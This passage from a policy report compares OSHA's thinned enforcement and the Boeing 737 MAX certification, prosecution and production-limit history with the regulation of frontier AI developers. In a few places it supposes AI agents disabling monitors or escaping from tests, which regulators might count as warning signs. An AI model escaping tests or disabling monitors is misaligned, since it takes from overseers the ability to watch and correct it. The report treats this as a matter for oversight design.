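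The Trump administration asked Congress to cut OSHA's budget by about 8 percent, from $632.3 million in 2025 to $582.4 million in 2026, as Truthout reported in *Report Finds Workers Are Less Safe After Trump's First Year in Office*. *Republican budget worsens underfunding of worker protection agencies* (Poydock 2026) reports that a House committee approved a 2027 bill in June 2026 that would cut funding for worker protection agencies. But the inspectors in Bloomberg Law's count had left before the 2026 budget year began. An agency can lose much of its staff without any vote in Congress if it doesn't replace people who leave.

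OSHA has also changed how it uses its remaining inspectors. Keeling says his approach balances enforcement and cooperation with industry. The AFL-CIO says the administration has told inspectors to focus on outreach and has reduced fines, according to LaborPress' *AFL-CIO's 2026 Death On The Job Report* (2026). Ayres and Braithwaite would approve of starting with persuasion, as long as employers still expected a penalty for ignoring it. But safety penalties in the new administration's first nine months were 47 percent lower than the average for earlier years. It seems unlikely that employers' compliance improved that much in so short a time.

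Congress can also narrow enforcement through conditions in the yearly spending law. For decades it has barred OSHA from spending money to inspect most farms with ten or fewer employees. Those farms still have the general duty, but OSHA can't check whether they meet it. *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the inspector general questioned nearly 500 inspections that OSHA may not have been allowed to make, and found that employers' injury data were missing. Missing data make it harder for OSHA to send inspectors where they would prevent the most injuries.

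OSHA has six inspectors for about 60,000 workplaces in West Virginia, down from ten in 2011, according to WTOP News' *OSHA has 6 inspectors to keep 60,000 West Virginia workplaces safe* (2026). In April 2026, a chemical reaction killed two workers at a metal refiner near Charleston. OSHA had cited the plant for safety violations in 2018 and had not inspected it since. The law didn't require another inspection. Enforcement that relies on complaints and accidents, as it also does under New York City's hiring law, can leave a dangerous site uninspected for years.

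Coal miners have stronger legal protection because a separate law requires federal inspectors to visit each mine several times a year. But the AFL-CIO says that the mine safety agency no longer has enough inspectors to do so. The requirement doesn't fund the inspections, though it does let the public see how far the agency has fallen short. None of the American AI laws requires its enforcer to carry out a set number of inspections.

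### How far the comparison goes

Workplace injuries are common, at about four a year for every 100 workers, so researchers can detect a 9 percent change with data from a few hundred workplaces. They cannot study AI catastrophes this way. Suppose five developers each had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of ten years without one would be 36 percent. If budget cuts doubled each developer's risk to 4 percent, that chance would still be 13 percent, and the public might conclude that the cuts had been harmless.

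An AI enforcer therefore has to count more frequent events, such as skipped tests, disabled monitors and escapes in which nobody gets hurt. Even these counts can mislead. A refinery with very few slips and falls may still be close to an explosion, because different precautions prevent each. Some evidence suggests that financial pressure makes rare disasters more likely, as it does everyday injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw cite research linking low profit margins at airlines to serious accidents, and debt at Chinese coal companies to deaths in their mines.

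Injured workers also know that they are hurt, and the workers' compensation system charges their employer for the injury, often without a lawsuit. AI developers pay no similar premium that rises each time an agent escapes from a test. The people at risk from a dangerous model are mostly outside the company and have no union to complain to.

AI is much easier to police than workplace safety in one respect, because there are only a few large frontier developers. OSHA will never have enough people to watch millions of workplaces, but even California's eight posts could cover those developers. A state could permanently station an examiner at each company for less than those posts cost, if it could find suitable people and had the legal power to send them in. But understanding what they saw there would be much harder for the examiners than spotting a missing guardrail is for a workplace inspector.

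## Boeing: delegated oversight and a settlement that was not carried through

Aviation regulators have long had to assess aircraft that manufacturers understand better than they do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore relies partly on manufacturers' employees to certify parts of their aircraft. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under this arrangement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US government then tried to change Boeing's behaviour with a criminal settlement and, after another accident, a limit on how many 737s it could build.

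### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

The FAA authorises a company to run a certification unit. The unit's members check designs, test results and finished aircraft against federal rules and make findings on the FAA's behalf, but the company pays them. The FAA decides which tasks to delegate, does the rest itself and supervises the unit.

The FAA delegates mainly because of cost. In March 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. It also delegates because the engineers who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it. When the MAX crashed, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 employees, and the FAA office supervising them had about 45.

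The MAX's larger engines made its nose pitch up in certain steep turns. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had been under intense pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and had kept costs and schedule tight. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the certification employees who responded said they felt undue pressure. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that at least four certification employees knew about the test and that none of them had told the FAA.

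An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. But a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that a different certification route wouldn't necessarily have made the MAX safer. The findings conflict less than they seem to, since delegation can work well on familiar parts and badly on a new system the regulator doesn't understand.

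In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve the people a company chooses for its unit and assign its own advisers to them. Companies may not interfere with the unit's work, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS.

These protections didn't end the pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly for interfering with safety officials' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The FAA said that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the member had found that the aircraft didn't comply with the rules. The proposed fine equals less than half an hour of Boeing's 2024 revenue of $66.5 billion.

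### What the deception saved

The criminal case concerned how much extra training MAX pilots needed, a decision that the FAA had not delegated. One group of FAA staff made that decision, and another judged whether the aircraft was airworthy. Boeing wanted training that a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours, because simulator sessions would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

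Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed, then extended it to almost the whole speed range. It told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group. When the MAX's chief technical pilot discovered the change in a simulator in November 2016, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In a statement attached to the US Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted that the two men then hid the change from the training group. A jury acquitted the chief pilot of fraud in 2022.

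The FAA's own staff made the training decision but relied on Boeing to tell them how the aircraft worked, so ending delegation would not have prevented this deception. AI regulators face the same risk when, as in California, one office receives a developer's reports and another enforces the law, because a company may give one office information that the other needs.

### The 2021 agreement

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to postpone the prosecution for three years. If Boeing met the terms of the agreement, prosecutors would drop the charge six months after the three years ended.

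The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* put the total payment at $2.51 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a fine. Another $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, less whatever Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million went to the victims' families. The fine equalled Boeing's own estimate of what simulator training would have cost it, so by itself it would deter only a company that was certain to be caught. The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing far more than the fine, roughly $20 billion.

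Boeing also had to run a programme to prevent and detect fraud and report on it at least every three months. Prosecutors didn't require an independent monitor, partly because they thought few employees had taken part in the deception and that senior managers had not helped with it.

Only the prosecutors could decide whether Boeing had broken the agreement. When victims' families contacted the Justice Department in February 2020, it wrongly told them that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, so they had no say in the terms. Judge Reed O'Connor later found that the department had violated their right to be consulted, but concluded he had no power to change the agreement.

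### The door plug and the breach

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug and reinstalled it without four bolts, and Boeing had no record of the removal. A lawyer for the families points out in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the accident happened two days before the three-year term ended. If the plug had stayed in place for another seven months, prosecutors might already have dropped the charge.

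In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. Its reasons, set out in an attachment to the 2025 agreement, mostly concerned the factory:

- Boeing's own assessments had warned that doing assembly steps out of order could produce unsafe aircraft, but senior executives put moving aircraft through the factory first.
- Workers often failed to record that they had removed parts.
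- Boeing received hundreds of reports of problems with the stamps that workers use to confirm that a job is finished, and it didn't test whether its extra training had helped.

Boeing employees rely on these records when they certify to the FAA that each aircraft is airworthy. Boeing built the larger compliance department it had promised but kept it out of the safety assessments in its factories. This fits what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, though the Justice Department also credited Boeing with real improvements. Boeing's executives still favoured the production schedule after the company had lost $20 billion.

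### Three versions of the punishment

This time the prosecutors did insist, and in July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. Some of the plea deal figures below come from *Boeing paying $1.1B as DOJ dismisses criminal fraud case*.

| Term | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | no, if Boeing complied | yes | no, if Boeing complies |
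| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | up to $487.2 million, counting the first fine | another $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | for the judge to decide | another $444.5 million |
| Outside check | none | independent monitor for three years | consultant hired by Boeing |
| Spending on compliance, quality and safety | no set sum | at least $455 million | at least $455 million |

Judge O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024. In his *Order* for the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, he objected that the deal required the parties to consider race in choosing the monitor and gave the court too small a role. HeraldNet quotes his view that the government's "attempt to ensure compliance has failed". Michigan Public (2024) reported that many families had also opposed the deal as too lenient.

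O'Connor couldn't write a stricter deal himself, so his refusal sent the case back to the prosecutors just before a change of government. Under President Trump, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. On 29 May 2025, less than a month before the planned trial, it signed an agreement not to prosecute Boeing.

Boeing's two fines add up to the maximum the law allowed, so the government carried out much of its original financial threat. But Boeing avoided a monitor it didn't choose and a conviction, which could have jeopardised its status as a federal contractor, according to Fortune (2025). The $455 million for safety is also less demanding than it looks. It counts spending from July 2024 until at least May 2027, or about 0.2 percent of Boeing's 2024 revenue a year, and Boeing doesn't have to show that it wouldn't have spent the money anyway.

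### The dismissal

The prosecutors still needed O'Connor's permission to drop the charge. They told him that the agreement secured the maximum fine and immediate compensation, that Boeing had improved its compliance programme, and that a jury might acquit the company. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the agreement, according to Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. The agreement provided about $1.3 million for each person killed.

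Other families wanted a trial. They argued that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction, that it could have been fined more, and that the time limit for bringing the charge again had passed. They also objected that the agreement made the judge's decision almost pointless, because prosecutors had promised not to prosecute Boeing even if he refused to dismiss the case.

O'Connor accepted much of this criticism in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He called the supposed risk of an acquittal "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He also noted that the government had once insisted on a monitor because Boeing couldn't reform itself, and now trusted Boeing to choose its own consultant. He still dismissed the charge in November 2025, because precedent allowed him to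 refuse only if the prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no real reasons or not consulted the victims.

Thirty-one families appealed. In 2023, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature. In March 2026, it held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* that the challenge no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement. The court also said it had no power to review the dismissal, though it thought prosecutors could bring the charge again if Boeing broke the new agreement. In May, it declined to rehear the case, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

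So the 2024 terms depended on the Justice Department continuing to want them. California's agreement with OpenAI has a similar weakness, because the state and the company can agree to end it, and the public can't enforce it.

### The production limit

The FAA acted faster than the prosecutors. On 24 January 2024, less than three weeks after the door-plug accident, it barred Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production above 38 aircraft a month. It could do this without going to court because Boeing needs the FAA's approval to manufacture aircraft. The FAA also sent more inspectors to the factories and gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to improve quality.

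Boeing and the FAA agreed to track six measures, including workers' proficiency, the hours spent redoing faulty work, shortages of parts and the number of unfinished jobs when an aircraft left the factory. The FAA apparently never published the scores Boeing had to reach, so outsiders couldn't check its judgement. In October 2025, the FAA allowed Boeing to build 42 aircraft a month after inspectors had reviewed the production lines.

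If Boeing earns $50 million from each 737, four more a month would bring in $200 million, and Boeing would recover the whole 2025 fine in about five weeks at the higher rate. Managers had to improve the factory to get that money, but nothing they did afterwards would change the fine.

The limit affected Boeing less than this suggests, though. Boeing delivered only 265 of its 737s in 2024, or about 22 a month, because it had slowed its production lines and its machinists went on strike. Production didn't reach the limit of 38 a month until spring 2025, so the limit held it back for only about five months. Airlines had also ordered years of production in advance, so the limit delayed deliveries more than it reduced sales.

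There is some evidence that quality improved. In the 2025 agreement, the Justice Department credited Boeing with "meaningful improvements" to its compliance programme, including some made under the FAA's increased oversight since January 2024. But the department was defending its decision not to prosecute and was describing controls against fraud rather than defects in aircraft. Boeing also got a new chief executive in August 2024 and inspected fuselages more strictly before accepting them, so nobody can say how much of any improvement came from the limit.

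### What carries over to AI developers

Members of Boeing's certification unit had legal authority, and since 2020 the law had forbidden Boeing to interfere with them, yet one still came under pressure to approve an aircraft that didn't comply. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would probably be easier to pressure, because they are backed only by a voluntary pledge. Auditors paid by the firms they audit face similar pressure.

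The production limit would be harder to copy for AI. The FAA could impose it quickly because Boeing already needed permission to build aircraft, while American AI developers need no licence to train or release a model. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, but only after finding, at least provisionally, that the provider broke the law. A closer equivalent would be a licence that capped the computing power a developer could use for its riskiest training until its safety record improved.

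That would require something to measure. Boeing builds nearly the same aircraft every day, so its rework hours are roughly comparable from month to month. AI models and their tests change much faster, but a regulator could still count escapes and disabled monitors if it could check the developer's logs.

A limit would probably hurt an AI developer more than it hurt Boeing. An airline that cancels an order may wait years for an Airbus, but many of a developer's customers could switch to a rival's model within days. The threat of a limit would therefore be stronger, and the developer would fight it harder. If the regulator limited only one company, the work might move to a less careful competitor.

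Governments may hesitate to punish an AI developer because they buy its products and consider it important to national security. A conviction was awkward for Boeing for the same reason. The FAA's limit avoided part of this problem because Boeing could keep selling aircraft, including to the government, while it fixed its factory.
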